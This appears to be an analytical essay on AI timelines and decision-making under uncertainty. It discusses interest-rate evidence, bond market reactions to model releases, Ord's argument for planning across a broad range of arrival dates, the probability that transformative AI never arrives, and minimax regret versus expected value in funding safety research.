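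Economists disagree about whether the prospect of AI raises interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that it does, in a model where a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much of the automated labour it controls. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model with the opposite result, in which the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. If the direction of the effect is in doubt, a low interest rate is weak evidence about whether transformative AI will arrive, and about when.

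Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US government bonds responded to 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, in some cases by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the standard theory, this means investors either expected slower growth in consumption or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty. They note that other theories can explain the fall without slower growth.

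They sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus median date for AGI moved earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around releases that moved it earlier but did not rise around the others, possibly because the date was a poor measure of the news. Judged by other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, even the releases that moved the date later seemed to be good news for AI progress on average. A reader who followed only the median date would have misjudged those releases.

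### Planning for a wide range of dates

In his essay on broad timelines, Ord argues that people choosing careers and projects should plan for the whole range of plausible dates instead of picking a side between short and long timelines. He recommends that they hedge against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, but also take on work that needs many years to produce results, such as founding organisations and research fields.

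His main worked example is a book about AI, which would take about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, and concludes that the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected. But if the book is useful only for managing the arrival of AI, that 80% includes futures in which AI never arrives and the book is of no use. The correct share is π − F(5), not 1 − F(5). For Ruth and Carl the difference is large:

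| | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives too soon for the book | 12.5% | 16% |
| AI has not arrived after five years | 87.5% | 84% |
| AI arrives after five years | 37.5% | 84% |

The book is worth less than half as much to Ruth as to Carl, although Ord's method makes it look slightly more worthwhile to her. Ord's own forecast gives "never" a probability of at most 10%, so for him the correct figure is between 70% and 80%, and his conclusion still holds. It would not hold for someone with Ruth's doubts. Founding a research field is an even more durable investment than writing a book.

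A commenter on the essay argued that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, and gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. The commenter thought early arrival would be riskier, and also easier to plan for because less would have changed by then. The commenter added that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas plans for late arrival are less useful if it comes early.

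That last argument applies to early and late arrival, but not to the possibility that advanced AI never arrives. Research into controlling an advanced AI may be as useful in 2045 as in 2030, but much less so if nobody ever builds one. Another commenter thought that people were doing too much research on making AI safe and too little to delay it. This commenter disagreed about which actions to take, but also assumed that AI will come.

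### Choosing without a single probability

An academic reviewer of Davidson's 2021 report thought its biggest gap was the lack of decision theory. The reviewer also objected to combining many uncertain models into a single probability, because this hides how little confidence anyone should have in the result. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get a 50% chance of heads.

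The reviewer's preferred method is to keep the models separate, give each a weight, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved. Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, and he illustrated the method with these payoffs:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
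|---|---|---|
| Invest in safety research | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose there are five equally plausible models, and AGI is far away in four of them and near in the fifth. Investing has an expected value of 3/5 and not investing has a value of 1, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. The regret from investing is 1 if AGI is far away, while the regret from not investing is 2 if AGI is near. Not investing therefore risks the largest regret, so someone who follows the reviewer's method invests.

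The answer this method gives depends on how many models there are, although it is an attractive way to be cautious. If the four "far away" models were merged into one with a weight of 4/5, the weighted regret would be 0.8 from investing and 0.4 from not investing, so the method would favour not investing. If they were instead merged into two, "late" and "never", with a weight of 2/5 each, both regrets would be 0.4, a tie. Maximising expected value gives the same answer in all three cases.

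The payoffs should also differ between "late" and "never". Safety research done today could still have some value if AGI arrives in 50 years, so a payoff of 0 is too low for "late", though it may be right for "never".

### When the next few years are enough

Many decisions don't require knowing π. An AI company deciding how to secure its next model, or a government deciding whether to hire more technical staff this year, mainly needs the probability that something important will happen soon. At very high discount rates, V is approximately f(0)/δ, which depends only on the chance of arrival in the near future.

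Even a patient funder can often avoid the question by paying for one year at a time. Suppose that the permanent institution has no building cost but needs money every year until AI arrives. With a 2% discount rate, the highest yearly cost worth paying, as a share of the eventual benefit, is:

| How the institution is funded | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Each year, with the option of closing it after 20 years | 3.3% | 3.5% |
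| By an endowment that can never be used for anything else | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Ruth and Carl almost agree if the institution can be closed later, although Ruth thinks AI may well never arrive. Carl would never close the institution, but Ruth needs the option because after 20 years she would otherwise be paying for something she expected never to be used.

A critic might add that any estimate of π is too speculative to act on. Curves with very different values of π fit the same answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Davidson's starting weight on "impossible" was a judgement, and no observation in the next few years is likely to settle the question.

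This is a good reason to prefer decisions that can be reversed, but decisions that can't be should still include π, because a calculation without it treats arrival as certain. A funder also doesn't need a precise estimate of π. In the example where the institution costs 0.5 to build, someone with Ruth's conditional timing should build it if π is above 0.5/0.82, or 61%. The choice is therefore the same at 70% as at 95%, but different at 50%.
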